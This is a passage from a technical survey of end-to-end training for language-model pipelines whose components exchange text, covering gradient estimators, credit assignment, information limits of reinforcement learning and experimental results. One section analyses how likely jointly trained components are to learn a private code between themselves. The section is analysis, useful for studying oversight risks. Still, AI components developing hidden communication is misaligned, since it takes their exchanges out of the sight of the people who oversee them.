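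Wang and Bui tried two ways to reduce the noise. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy term with a Gumbel-Rao estimate. ReinMax-CV keeps the term but subtracts a closely correlated quantity and adds back an estimate of its average, which cancels part of the noise. One of the two methods had the lowest test loss in five of six settings, but the margin was less than 0.7 on losses of 100 or more, and both run at about a third of ReinMax's speed. Wang and Bui also looked for a more accurate formula and concluded that it could bring little further improvement. Better approximations would need either second derivatives or the slope at a blend halfway between two options.

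The progress since 2020 has therefore been mostly on small image models with a few dozen choices. None of these comparisons covers a language model writing a paragraph, which involves hundreds of choices among tens of thousands of tokens.

### What the downstream component has to supply

All the methods in this section ask more of the downstream component than the score-function estimator does.

| Method | What the downstream component receives in training | What it has to supply |
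| --- | --- | --- |
| Score-function estimator | The real choice | A reward |
| Straight-through estimators, Gumbel-Rao, ReinMax | The real choice | The derivative of the loss with respect to that choice |
| Plain Gumbel-softmax | A blend of the options | The same derivative, and sensible behaviour on blends |

Making the choice continuous is not enough, because the function that uses it must also accept continuous inputs, as Potapczynski, Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019) point out in *Invertible Gaussian Reparameterization*. Their own method replaces the Gumbel noise with transformed Gaussian noise but has the same requirement. For example, a neural network can process a mix of 60% of one embedding and 40% of another, though its output may not be useful, while a calculator cannot perform 60% of an addition.

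The Sydney Opera House pipeline would need at least two changes before these methods could train its query writer. A neural retriever would have to replace the word-matching search engine, and a smooth score, such as the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer, would have to replace the reward of 1 or 0.

### Gradients through generated text

Suppose a second language model reads the query writer's words, with no search engine in between. The writer sent "history", which had probability 0.6, but could have sent "architect", which had probability 0.4. Backpropagation through the second model gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The dot product of this gradient with any word's embedding estimates how well that word would have done, where lower is better. Suppose the dot product is 0.5 for "history" and −1.0 for "architect". The average,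 weighted by probability, is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.1.

The straight-through derivative of the loss with respect to a word's raw score is the word's probability times the difference between its number and the average. For "architect" this is 0.4 × (−1.0 + 0.1) = −0.36, so training raises the score of "architect" even though the writer did not send it. This is an advantage over the score-function estimator. But because the derivative is proportional to the word's probability, training barely changes the score of a word to which the writer assigns almost no probability, however good that word would be.

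Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Rank*, train two language models in this way. A generator reads a question and up to 50 documents and writes a reasoning text about them. A scorer then reads the same material followed by the reasoning, and ranks each document by how much attention the reasoning tokens pay to it. One training step works as follows:

1. The generator samples a reasoning text, without recording any gradients.
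2. The generator processes the finished text again to obtain its probabilities at every position.
3. The scorer receives the embeddings of the real tokens, with the probabilities attached by the stop trick.
4. A single backward pass updates both models.

Yan and colleagues ran ablations with a 4-billion-parameter model to separate the contributions of the generator and the scorer. They measured the share of relevant documents ranked in the top three, averaged over nine benchmarks. The share was 71.73% with both models untrained. Training only the generator added 1.52 percentage points, and training only the scorer added 4.62. Training both raised the share to 76.70%, 0.35 points above training the scorer alone. The gradient therefore crossed the text and helped somewhat, but nearly all the improvement came from the scorer, which the gradient reaches without crossing the text. They also tried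 reinforcement learning on the generator and saw no notable gain over training the scorer alone.

*Re3Rank* depends on several conditions that many pipelines lack. Both models start from the same base model and share a vocabulary, so the generator's probability for token 5,000 applies to the scorer's embedding 5,000. Two models from different developers might split "Utzon" into different tokens, so one model's probabilities would not match the other's embeddings. A trainer would then have to build a differentiable translation between the two vocabularies or go back to the score-function estimator.

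One problem with long messages is the number of probabilities, which reaches 150 million for a message of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000. A bigger problem is that each token affects the ones after it. If the generator had written "architect" instead of "history", it would probably have continued differently. The *Re3Rank* update treats the rest of the text as fixed, so it captures each token's direct effect on the scorer but misses its effect on later tokens. Plain Gumbel-softmax could include that effect only if the generator took its own blends as input as it wrote, and any error from one blend would then carry over into the next.

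These methods normally don't work with a model behind a commercial API, because the API gives no access to embeddings or to the gradient at the model's input. The score-function estimator still works when such a model is downstream.

### Differentiable choice of documents

Retrieval suits these methods better than free text does because a neural retriever chooses from a limited set of documents and already gives each one a numerical score.

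*Stochastic RAG* (Zamani and Bendersky, 2024) extends the Gumbel-max trick from one choice to several. It adds Gumbel noise to every document's score and takes the k documents with the highest totals, which is equivalent to sampling k documents without replacement. The language model receives those real documents. In the backward pass, a softmax over the noisy scores replaces the selection, so the retriever can be trained on the loss.

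They also found a way to train on measures that have no derivative, such as whether an answer matches the correct one exactly. The system collects ten candidate answers for each question, including the correct one, and computes each candidate's score in advance. The training objective is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the probability the system gives that answer. This sum can be differentiated because the scores are constants and the probabilities have derivatives.

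Zamani and Bendersky applied this to FiD-Light, at the time the best system on six of the seven datasets they used. The larger version, with 3 billion parameters, improved on all seven, with gains ranging from 0.3 points on a fact-checking dataset to 3.0 points on a dataset about filling in missing facts. An answer earns credit only if the system also retrieved the right supporting documents. They added the new objective and the gradient through retrieval at the same time, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributed.

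One problem with selecting documents is that the reader model receives only the selected ones. Gong, Sun and Li (2026) point out in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* that the gradient in the usual training method adjusts the relative weights of documents already selected, but doesn't directly indicate which others to select. Continuous relaxations can provide that information, but they typically require running the downstream model on all the candidates, which takes a lot of compute when there are many.

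Gong and colleagues combine both approaches. Backpropagation adjusts the weights of the selected documents, and a score-function term trains the selector in which sets of documents to choose. A multiplier between 0 and 1 on the score-function term controls how much of its noise enters the update. Using the full term gives an unbiased gradient, while dropping it keeps the noise low but leaves a large bias. Intermediate values worked best. On a synthetic problem, selectors trained with the combined gradient picked the best item more than 20% more accurately than those trained with methods that drop or approximate the score-function term. In the retrieval experiments, the researchers trained only the component that ranks the documents and kept the language model frozen. Backpropagation still works through a frozen component because its derivatives exist even when its weights aren't updated.

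### Passing vectors instead of text

Much of this difficulty disappears if the components exchange internal representations instead of text, because gradients can pass through these representations without a substitute derivative.

The smallest step away from text is a soft token. A model passes on a blend of the embeddings of "history" and "architect", weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one word. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) studies models that reason by feeding such blends back to themselves. A plain blend involves no random draw, so the paper adds randomness. One version uses the Gumbel-softmax formula. Another draws the blend's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that sum to one. Using the model's probabilities directly as the distribution's parameters gave blends that were almost single tokens, so this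 version first multiplies the probabilities by a scaling factor.

*CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the documents in a retrieval pipeline with vectors. A compressor, trained beforehand on questions about two million Wikipedia articles and paraphrases of them, turns each document into a short series of vectors. A query component turns the question into vectors of the same kind and scores each document by its similarity to the question. A generator then reads the vectors of the best-scoring documents and writes the answer.

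Picking the documents is still a discrete choice, so He et al. use a straight-through estimator. It works well here because the vectors of all 20 candidate documents are already in memory. The generator's gradient shows which direction in vector space would lower the loss, and the dot product of that direction with each candidate's vectors estimates whether that document would have helped. Even documents that the system did not select get a training signal, without the generator having to read them. The query component and the generator both learn from a single loss, which measures the generator's error in predicting the correct answer, so nobody has to label documents as relevant.

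In a retrieval test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two documents, He and colleagues included the right documents among the 20 candidates. *CLaRa* placed 96.21% of those right documents in its top five, against 85.93% for the best comparison system trained on relevance labels.

Passing vectors instead of text removed most of the generator's input but did not clearly make final answers more accurate than joint training through text. With documents compressed 16-fold, *CLaRa* averaged 40.30 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, over four datasets. DRO, which also trains retrieval and generation together but passes ordinary text, averaged 41.96. *CLaRa* reports that it surpasses DRO, but its own table shows it ahead on only one of the four datasets.

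The vectors are also harder to inspect. He and colleagues projected the query vectors onto the model's vocabulary to find the words they most resembled. For a question about the nephew of the American footballer Ivory Lee Brown, the list included "NFL" and "Oklahoma". Both words appear in the document with the answer but not in the question, so the query component had evidently learned to predict what the document would contain. But the list also included "Ned", "Neil", "Howard" and "Kentucky", and someone without the document would struggle to tell which words were useful.

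Replacing a component also becomes harder, because only a generator trained on this compressor's vectors can read them, whereas any language model can read text. Changing the compressor would also mean compressing the whole document collection again, so He and colleagues kept it frozen during joint training.

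## What does a discrete boundary cost in noise and data?

In the two-message example, the score-function estimator averages 0.125, which is the true gradient, but each episode gives an estimate of +0.5, −0.5 or 0. A trainer therefore has to run enough episodes for the average to be accurate enough to use, and each episode takes computing time.

That number depends on the variance, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. At p = 0.5, the pipeline succeeds in 55% of episodes, and each success gives an estimate whose square is 0.25. The average square is therefore 0.1375, and subtracting the square of the mean (0.0156) leaves a variance of 0.1219. Averaging over N episodes divides the variance by N. To reduce the standard error (the typical error of the average) to a tenth of the gradient, the trainer needs 0.1219 / 0.0125² = 780 episodes.

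Subtracting a baseline from every reward reduces the number of episodes needed. With the average reward of 0.55 as the baseline, a success counts as 0.45 and a failure as −0.55. The mean estimate is still 0.125, but the variance falls to 0.0463 and the number of episodes to 296. Failures, which contributed nothing before, now change the weights to make the message that preceded them less likely.

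### More choices, more noise

Suppose a pipeline makes n choices, picking the right or wrong option with equal probability each time, and each right choice adds 1/n to the chance of passing. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the baseline is 0.5. For any one choice, the gradient estimate from a single run is +0.25 or −0.25. With ten choices, a right choice raises the chance of passing from 45% to 55%, so the estimate has the correct sign on 55% of runs. With 100 choices, it has the correct sign on 50.5% of runs.

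The true gradient for one choice is 1/(4n), and the variance is 1/16 − 1/(16n²). Dividing the variance by the squared gradient gives n² − 1, and an error of 10% takes 100 times that many episodes. If the reward instead reports the exact fraction of right choices, the ratio is only n − 1. If the pipeline passes only when every choice is right, the ratio without a baseline is 2ⁿ − 1. (A baseline would hardly help there, because the average reward is already close to zero.)

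| Number of choices | Each right choice adds 1/n to the chance of passing | Reward reports the fraction right | Pass only if all are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 102,300 |
| 20 | 39,900 | 1,900 | about 105 million |
| 100 | 999,900 | 9,900 | about 10³² |

These episode counts are for a 10% error, and they overstate how much data training needs. The same episodes can be used to estimate the gradient for every choice at once. Training also works with much rougher estimates. With ten choices and a pass/fail reward, an average over 99 episodes has an error as large as the gradient, but still has the right sign about 84% of the time. A 1,000-token message also contains fewer than 1,000 evenly balanced choices, because a language model is nearly certain of most tokens, and those tokens add little to the gradient or its noise.

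The calculation is the same whether the choices are ten words in one query or one decision by each of ten components. In both cases, the trainer has to separate the effect of one choice on the final reward from the effects of everything else that varied in the same run. This statistical problem is called credit assignment.

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) splits the noise in one agent's gradient into three parts, which come from the situation, the other agents' actions and the agent's own action. A baseline reduces only the third part. In the running example, the choice of query matters a lot for some questions and not at all for those the reader can answer from memory, so the query writer's gradient differs from question to question. No baseline removes that variation.

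### How much one pass or fail can teach

Information theory sets a separate limit on how much a pass/fail reward can convey. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the pipeline succeeds with probability P, the reward carries −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) bits on average. This peaks at one bit when the success rate is 50% and falls to 0.08 bits at 1%, where the trainer could have predicted almost every failure. Even the full bit mostly reflects luck. In the ten-choice example, the outcome carries about 0.007 bits about any particular choice.

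A learner that has to memorize a number between 1 and 1,000 needs one episode if it is shown the number, but about 500 guesses on average if it is told only whether each guess is right or wrong. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, describes 60 training runs on a memorization task of this kind. The number of episodes needed grew in proportion to the number of options under a right-or-wrong reward, and stayed constant when the learner saw the answer.

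Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to language models. LoRA trains only an adapter. In one experiment, the lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million weights, so the lab expected it to have ample room to store all the information from the run. The adapter performed as well as training all the weights. This result is consistent with the information limit but does not establish it, because the task may have needed only a small change to the model.

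The limit tightens as episodes get longer. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that a model learning to predict text gets about 3 bits per token for most of its training. Reinforcement learning supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token when reasoning chains exceed 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth of a bit per token when tasks take a million tokens. Ord adds that these are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that information varies greatly in value. Knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is.

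*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) bases its disagreement on that caveat. It accepts the bit count but points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in language models within ten update steps, which is hardly possible with ordinary text prediction. Its explanation is that the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern the task. Text prediction supplies far more bits, but most are unrelated to the task and act as noise when only the task matters.

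The essay is openly speculative and reports no experiments. It also relies on a doubtful comparison between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning a model on its own successful runs. It treats fine-tuning as the denser signal and takes its weaker results as evidence that density is not what matters. But the model wrote the tokens in those runs itself, so they add no information beyond which runs succeeded. Fine-tuning on fresh successes, as *Aviary* nearly does, amounts to using the score-function estimator without a baseline. The weaker results could therefore come from the missing baseline or from reusing old runs.

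Still, bits per episode measure how much a component can learn from a reward, and a component that already does most of its job may have little left to learn, so a few bits may be enough. *How Can LLM RL Work* acknowledges that a few bits are not enough to learn a language from scratch, and that training stalls when almost no run succeeds.

### What the remedies save

The best-known remedy is a better baseline. If half of all tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, subtracting the overall average of 0.5 leaves an average squared difference of 0.25 between reward and baseline. Subtracting each task's own average cuts this by almost two thirds, to 0.09. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected reward for the given prompt as the optimal baseline, which is a good rule of thumb but not exact. In the two-message example at p = 0.8, using the average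 reward of 0.70 as the baseline gives a variance of 0.046, but a baseline of 0.40 gives 0.032. The rarer message has a larger effect on the weights, so the best baseline is closer to that message's average reward.

A trainer does not know a task's average reward in advance. One estimate is GRPO's group average, the mean reward over several runs of the same task. It needs no extra model, but it provides no training signal when every run in the group gets the same reward. With eight runs per task and a 1% success rate, every run fails in about 92% of groups.

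The alternative is a critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward. A critic can supply a baseline from a single run. If its prediction doesn't depend on the choice being evaluated, its errors leave more noise in the gradient but don't bias it. If the trainer uses the prediction in place of the real reward, the errors bias the gradient. Critics have done worse than simple group averages in language-model training, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*.

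To assign credit to one component, a trainer can use a counterfactual baseline, which is the reward expected if that component made its typical choice and the others acted as they did. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, called COMA. A central critic predicts the reward for each action an agent could have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed. The trainer then averages these predictions, weighted by the agent's own probabilities, and subtracts the result as the baseline.

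How much a counterfactual baseline reduces the number of episodes needed depends on where the noise comes from. If the reward in the ten-choice example is the exact fraction of choices that are right, a perfect baseline cancels the noise from the other nine choices and leaves none. If the reward is pass or fail, the same baseline only cuts the number of episodes from 9,900 to 9,000, because most of the noise comes from the final random draw.

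*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats giving every agent the plain final reward, which is common practice, as using a baseline of zero. It proves that a counterfactual baseline reduces the variance under a stated condition. Some such condition is necessary because a bad baseline can increase the variance. In the two-message example at p = 0.5, a fixed baseline reduces the variance if it lies between 0 and 1.1 and increases it outside that range.

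A trainer can measure the effect of a different message by substituting it, running the rest of the team to the end, and observing the reward. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which calls credit assignment the central obstacle to training language-model teams from one final reward, does this with a method named C3. This avoids the bias of a critic that predicts the reward, but takes many more runs. Trying four alternatives for each message takes 180 extra component calls in a chain of ten components, equal to 18 complete runs, and 760 extra calls in a chain of 20.

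*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 84 works and found only one, C3, that explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages. Most methods assign credit to whole agents or roles.

Intermediate rewards can save the most episodes. In the table above, scoring partial success reduces the number needed at 100 choices from a million to 9,900. However, someone has to define partial success, and Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits even from a finely graded score. Comments in words may carry more information. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a learner guessing how a coin will land. "Miss" carries one bit, but adding that the guess was too optimistic and the coin seems to favour tails carries substantially more.

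Where the downstream function has derivatives, a trainer can use them to reduce the noise without accepting all the bias of a straight-through method. REBAR, which Wang and Bui describe, corrects the score-function estimate much as ReinMax-CV corrects ReinMax. It uses a quantity based on the Gumbel-softmax blend to reduce the noise without changing the estimate's mean. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) uses derivatives of the reward to propose edits to a sampled text, then includes the accepted edits in an ordinary score-function update. This helps the trainer find successful messages that the component might otherwise rarely sample.

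### Estimators compared

The early evidence on how much derivatives save in practice comes from small agents that had to invent a code. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared RIAL, in which agents learned what to send from the team's reward alone, with DIAL, in which the receiver's gradients flowed back to the sender.

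One task was a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time and can leave a message only by switching a light on or off. They win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents with separate weights did no better than agents that could not communicate. In a harder task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to identify the other's digit from four one-bit messages. DIAL reached optimal performance, while RIAL failed to learn.

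Foerster and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified game. The sender and receiver each see a random bit, the sender sends a one-bit message, and the receiver acts. The action earns +1 or −1 depending on both observed bits. Until the receiver has learned to interpret the message, every message earns zero on average, so the reward gives the sender no reason to prefer one. Gradients from the receiver don't cancel like this, because they also depend on what the receiver saw and did. *COSAC* (2026), which trains teams of language models that build on one another's work, includes a similar game as a test because a reward model that scores each agent separately misses such interactions.

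The comparison between RIAL and DIAL overstates the problem for the score-function estimator on a text channel. RIAL used Q-learning, which predicts the value of each option, and DIAL sent noisy continuous numbers during training and converted them to bits only afterwards.

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) reports a cleaner test, comparing the score-function estimator with straight-through Gumbel-softmax when both used discrete messages throughout. A sender saw a photograph and described it in up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a receiver had to pick the photograph out of 128. The score-function estimator usually took five times as many updates and generally learned a less effective code, but it did better when messages were one symbol long. Havrylov and Titov suggest that being unbiased mattered more than having low noise in this easy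 setting. With plain Gumbel-softmax, which sends blends of symbols in training, the success rate fell by up to 20% when the agents had to switch to real symbols.

They also checked the bias directly and found that, after 400 updates, the straight-through direction was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99% of the time. A biased estimate can therefore be good enough to follow, at least on this task. In the one-bit example with the loss (m − 0.45)², following the estimate would have failed because its sign was wrong.

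In later comparisons, the results again depended on the difficulty of the problem. Liu and colleagues tested ReinMax, their less biased straight-through method, against RODEO, a score-function method with extra noise reduction. ReinMax had the lower loss on three image datasets, by about 2.4 to 7.5 points when RODEO evaluated the loss three times per update. The score-function methods did better on simpler problems or with larger batches. Vanneste and colleagues compared only methods that use the receiver's gradients, all within the same architecture. Their own method was the only one that did not fail on any task. It adds noise to the sender's output, sends an actual bit, and uses a smooth function in the backward pass.

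None of these experiments used pretrained language models. *Re3Rank*, the two-model document ranker, comes closest. In it, training the generator as well, whether with gradients through the text or with reinforcement learning, improved little on training the scorer alone. A fivefold difference between small networks learning a code from scratch is weak evidence about models that can already communicate in English.

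### Is the cost itself a barrier?

The best remaining defence of the barrier is that training across a text interface, though possible, is too noisy and needs too much data to be practical, so components will stay as their designers made them.

Its main support is a calculation of how many episodes are needed when success is rare. If a pipeline succeeds only when every choice is right, and its overall success rate is P, then the ratio of the gradient estimate's variance to the squared gradient for each choice is 1/P − 1, regardless of the number of choices. Estimating the gradient with 10% error takes 100 episodes at a success rate of 50%, 9,900 at 1% and 99,900 at 0.1%. Longer pipelines lower P and also require more computation per episode.

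Reinforcement learning for joint retrieval and generation is unstable and computationally heavy, according to He and colleagues. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* that earlier joint training methods had biased or high-variance gradients. Both groups were introducing rival methods and had reason to stress these faults, but neither concluded that the retriever and the generator should stay separate. Cao and colleagues' less noisy estimator beat two earlier methods on five datasets.

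The same arithmetic shows why pretrained models weaken the defence. If a pipeline makes ten choices and gets each one right half the time, it gets all ten right once in 1,024 runs, and the trainer needs 102,300 episodes. If a pretrained model gets each choice right 90% of the time, the pipeline succeeds on 35% of runs and the trainer needs about 190 episodes. With fifty such choices, it needs about 19,000. Thinking Machines Lab counts 5.3 million episodes in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, so developers already run far more than that when they think the result is worth it.

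Developers also deliberately raise the success rate. *How Can LLM RL Work* describes "mid-training", in which a model first learns from examples that resemble the target behaviour, partly so that enough runs succeed once reinforcement learning begins. Developers have trained parts of even long pipelines. Zhang's clearest public example of trained coordination is Kimi's Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which one component assigns work to others. Moonshot reports that a 2026 version handles up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, although Zhang takes these figures to describe the system in use, not its training runs.

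As computing gets cheaper, any remaining protection weakens, but unevenly. If the price of an episode halves every year, a training run that is 1,000 times too expensive becomes affordable in ten years. But if each added choice doubles the number of episodes needed, the same budget covers only one more choice each year.

The need for many episodes therefore protects best against behaviour that the components almost never produce by chance. Suppose the query writer includes its own guess at the answer in 2% of queries, and this raises the success rate from 30% to 70%. Estimating the gradient for that habit to within 10% takes about 11,400 episodes, or 0.2% of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A private code between the query writer and the reader would be much harder to learn, because both would have to produce their halves of it in the same run. If each did so independently in one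 run in 1,000, both would do so in only one run in a million. Training would then have almost nothing to reinforce, unless small steps toward the code also earned a reward.

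## What happens when a whole language-model pipeline is trained on its result?

Since 2025, several groups have trained pipelines whose components exchange only text, using a measure of the final output as the training signal. Training all the components usually worked better than training one, but often by only a few percentage points. In some runs, joint training made the pipeline much worse.

### Training all the components or only one

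Chen, Yan and colleagues trained a pipeline much like the one in the Sydney Opera House example (*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A rewriter turns the question into one or more sub-questions, and a retriever fetches ten documents in total. A selector then lists the numbers of the useful documents, and a generator reads those documents and answers the question. The retriever stayed frozen. The other three components were a single model, Llama-3-8B, with three different prompts, so every update changed the same weights.

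The model first learned each job by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning then gave all three components the same reward, the F1 score of the final answer. Each component also lost reward for breaking its own rules. For example, the rewriter lost 0.5 for writing more than four sub-questions, and the selector lost 1 for listing a document twice.

Compared with imitation alone, joint training raised F1 from 44.7 to 48.3 on HotpotQA and from 43.0 to 46.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, another dataset whose questions need several documents. On AmbigQA, which has simpler questions, F1 rose from 46.7 to 48.6.

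Chen and colleagues also rebuilt two earlier systems in which reinforcement learning trains only one component. The system that trains the rewriter scored 2.0 to 2.7 points lower than the jointly trained pipeline, and the one that trains a selector scored 2.8 to 3.8 points lower. These systems lack one of the pipeline's components, so the comparison isn't exact. In a closer test, they kept the whole pipeline but left one component at a time out of the joint training. Training all three gave the best results on every dataset. Leaving out the selector lowered performance the least, which they attribute to the generator having learned to cope with useless documents.

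One example shows how the components' behaviour changed. The question was what the conference of the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team was called from 1988 to 1996. Before joint training, the rewriter produced only a question about which conference the team plays in. None of the ten retrieved documents contained the answer, the selector kept eight of them, and the generator wrongly answered "Yankee Conference". After joint training, the rewriter added a second sub-question, "name of the conference from 1988 to 1996". That search found an article on the America East Conference, the selector kept only that article, and the generator gave the right answer, the North Atlantic Conference. The second sub-question is poor by human standards because it does not say which conference it means, but it worked with this retriever.

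When Chen and colleagues substituted two other retrievers after training, the pipeline's scores went up, but its lead over the best rival shrank from between 1.8 and 2.7 points of F1 to between 0.3 and 1.4. Some of the original lead may have come from compensating for the first retriever's weaknesses.

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, trained two components with separate weights. The Engineer writes a harness, a program that runs around another model and can, for instance, track which steps are complete and give the model its next instruction. The Solver attempts the task with that harness. They then used the Solver's success or failure to train both components, each on the tokens it wrote.

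With models of about 9 billion parameters, this system completed 97.0% of household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, 45.8% of shopping tasks in WebShop and 68.0% of database tasks in DBBench, an average of 70.3%. The best comparison system, which fine-tunes a Solver first and then trains a harness writer around it, averaged 64.2%. Most of the difference came from ALFWorld, where the comparison system scored 84.0%. The gap was less than 3 points on each of the other two benchmarks.

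Wu and colleagues used ALFWorld to measure how much the Engineer's training contributed. When they froze the Engineer but let it keep writing new programs, the Solver reached 90.5%. When they trained only the Engineer, the system reached 80.5%. They then took the final Solver from joint training and changed only its harness. It succeeded on 91.5% of tasks without a harness, 92.5% with a program from the untrained Engineer and 96.5% with one from the trained Engineer, so about four points came from the Engineer's training alone.

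The ALFWorld training took only 1,152 episodes, in 144 rounds of eight. Both components had already learned from examples of agent tasks, and an untrained pair in a related run succeeded 83% of the time, so rewards were common from the start.

### Learning from preferences about the final output

A trainer can also use comparisons, in which a person or program picks the better of two outputs. Wang and colleagues motivate this with a case where a user wanted three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier, and GPT-4 wrote the prompts for the image generator DALL-E. The prompts described increasing anger and each picture matched its prompt, but the pictures showed no clear progression. Examples of good prompts or accurate pictures would not have exposed this fault, because each component worked well on its own.

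Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train one model on such comparisons. DPO starts with a frozen copy of the model, called the reference. For any output, let Δ be its log-probability under the current weights minus its log-probability under the reference. The loss for one comparison is

−log sigmoid( β (Δ of the preferred output − Δ of the rejected output) )

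where β is a constant that the trainer chooses. Lowering the loss makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one.

In a pipeline, the probability of a complete run is a product with one factor per component, as in the policy-gradient derivation. If the first component reads the input x and writes a message y, and the second reads both and writes the output z, then

Δ = [log p₁(y | x) − log p₁,ref(y | x)] + [log p₂(z | x, y) − log p₂,ref(z | x, y)]

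One preference about the final output therefore becomes a sum of likelihood terms, each involving a single component, and no gradient has to pass through y.

Suppose that training has raised the first component's log-probability by 0.4 for the message in the preferred run and lowered it by 0.2 for the message in the rejected run. It has also raised the second component's log-probability by 0.2 for the preferred output and by 0.1 for the rejected one. The difference in Δ is (0.4 + 0.2) − (−0.2 + 0.1) = 0.7. With β = 0.5, the sigmoid of 0.35 is 0.587, so the update multiplies both components' gradients by 0.5 × (1 − 0.587) = 0.21, down from 0.25 at the start of training. This multiplier depends on the total difference, so if one component learns to favour the preferred run, the other's gradient is scaled down too.

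This version can train on a fixed collection of past runs, but only if it includes the messages. Most preference datasets contain only a question and two final answers. For these, Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of a final answer by adding up its probability over a few likely messages. The first component generates new messages after each update. Using two messages worked as well as using four.

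They also prove that, in an ideal case, the version with recorded messages produces final outputs with the relative frequencies that the preferences imply. This case requires unlimited comparisons that cover every possible message and a reference that treats all outputs alike. But the proof also implies that the probability of a run at this optimum depends only on its final output, so the message has no effect on the answer. The guarantee therefore covers the quality of the output, but not whether the first component does anything useful.

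In the first experiment, Llama-3-8B wrote three captions and the image generator Stable Diffusion drew a picture for each. A quality such as brightness had to increase from one picture to the next. An automatic scorer supplied 6,000 comparisons. The second experiment used two copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model that did not share weights during training. The first copy answered a question and the second revised the answer. A GPT-4 model then judged whether the revised answer beat the preferred answer in the dataset.

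| Components trained | Pictures in the right order | Wins against the dataset's preferred answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 32% | 12.8% |
| First only, on system preferences | 65% | 16.0% |
| Second only, on system preferences | 38% | 18.1% |
| Each separately, with ordinary DPO | not tested | 16.6% |
| Both, on system preferences | 73% | 19.8% |

The image result is the stronger of the two, since the share of sequences in order was 8 percentage points higher with joint training than with training the caption writer alone. Joint training also beat drawing four sequences from the untrained system and keeping the highest-scoring one, which gave 67%.

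The second experiment had only 193 test questions, so joint training's lead over training the second model alone amounts to about three questions. The results were similar in direct comparisons with the untrained pipeline: the jointly trained pipeline won 66.4% of them, the one with only the second model trained won 63.9%, and the separately trained one won 57.3%. Training on preferences about the whole system evidently helped more than separate training did, but the benefit of training both models on those preferences is less certain.

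### Several components against a single model

Even a well-trained pipeline may be no better than one model with the same training. Lu and colleagues tested this with NeuroMAS, which arranges language-model components in layers like a neural network. Each component receives the original question and the messages from the previous layer, and writes a separate message to each component in the next. A final component writes the answer. The prompts give each component's position but assign no roles such as planner or critic. The components share one frozen model, Qwen3-0.6B, but each has its own adapter. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

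Lu and colleagues trained the single model in the comparison with the same reward and algorithm, and gave it a larger adapter so that it had as many trainable weights (6.9 million) as the three-component network.

| Benchmark | Single model | Three components | Seven components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 46.0% | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| Navigate (following directions) | 42.0% | 45.5% | 51.0% |
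| Abstract algebra | 29.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| College physics | 24.5% | 44.1% | 39.2% |
| Professional medicine | 43.0% | 48.0% | 43.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.7% | 30.5% | 31.7% |

The three-component network averaged 43.9%, about 10 points more than the single model. MALT and CoLLM-CC, two earlier methods for training systems that make three calls, averaged 38.4% and 39.0%. Seven components did no better on average than three, although they had more than twice as many trainable weights.

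Extra trainable weights therefore don't explain the three-component network's gain. Extra calls may explain part of it, since the network runs the model three times for each question and the single model runs once. On abstract algebra, Lu and colleagues let the trained single model answer three times and took a majority vote. It scored 37%, only 2 points below the network, so most of the 10-point gain disappeared. With seven calls each, the gap was 10 points, but the seven-component network also had more trainable weights. Lu and colleagues did not repeat this test on the other benchmarks.

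The results also vary between runs. In a shorter version of the training on ARC-Challenge, changing only the random seed lowered the three-component network's score from 48.3% to 43.3%. A gain of 5 points on one benchmark could therefore be chance, though the gains of 10 points or more on four of the six benchmarks are less likely to be. A test with a 7-billion-parameter model adds little evidence because it used only 33 new competition problems, of which the network solved five (15.2%) and the single model three (9.1%).

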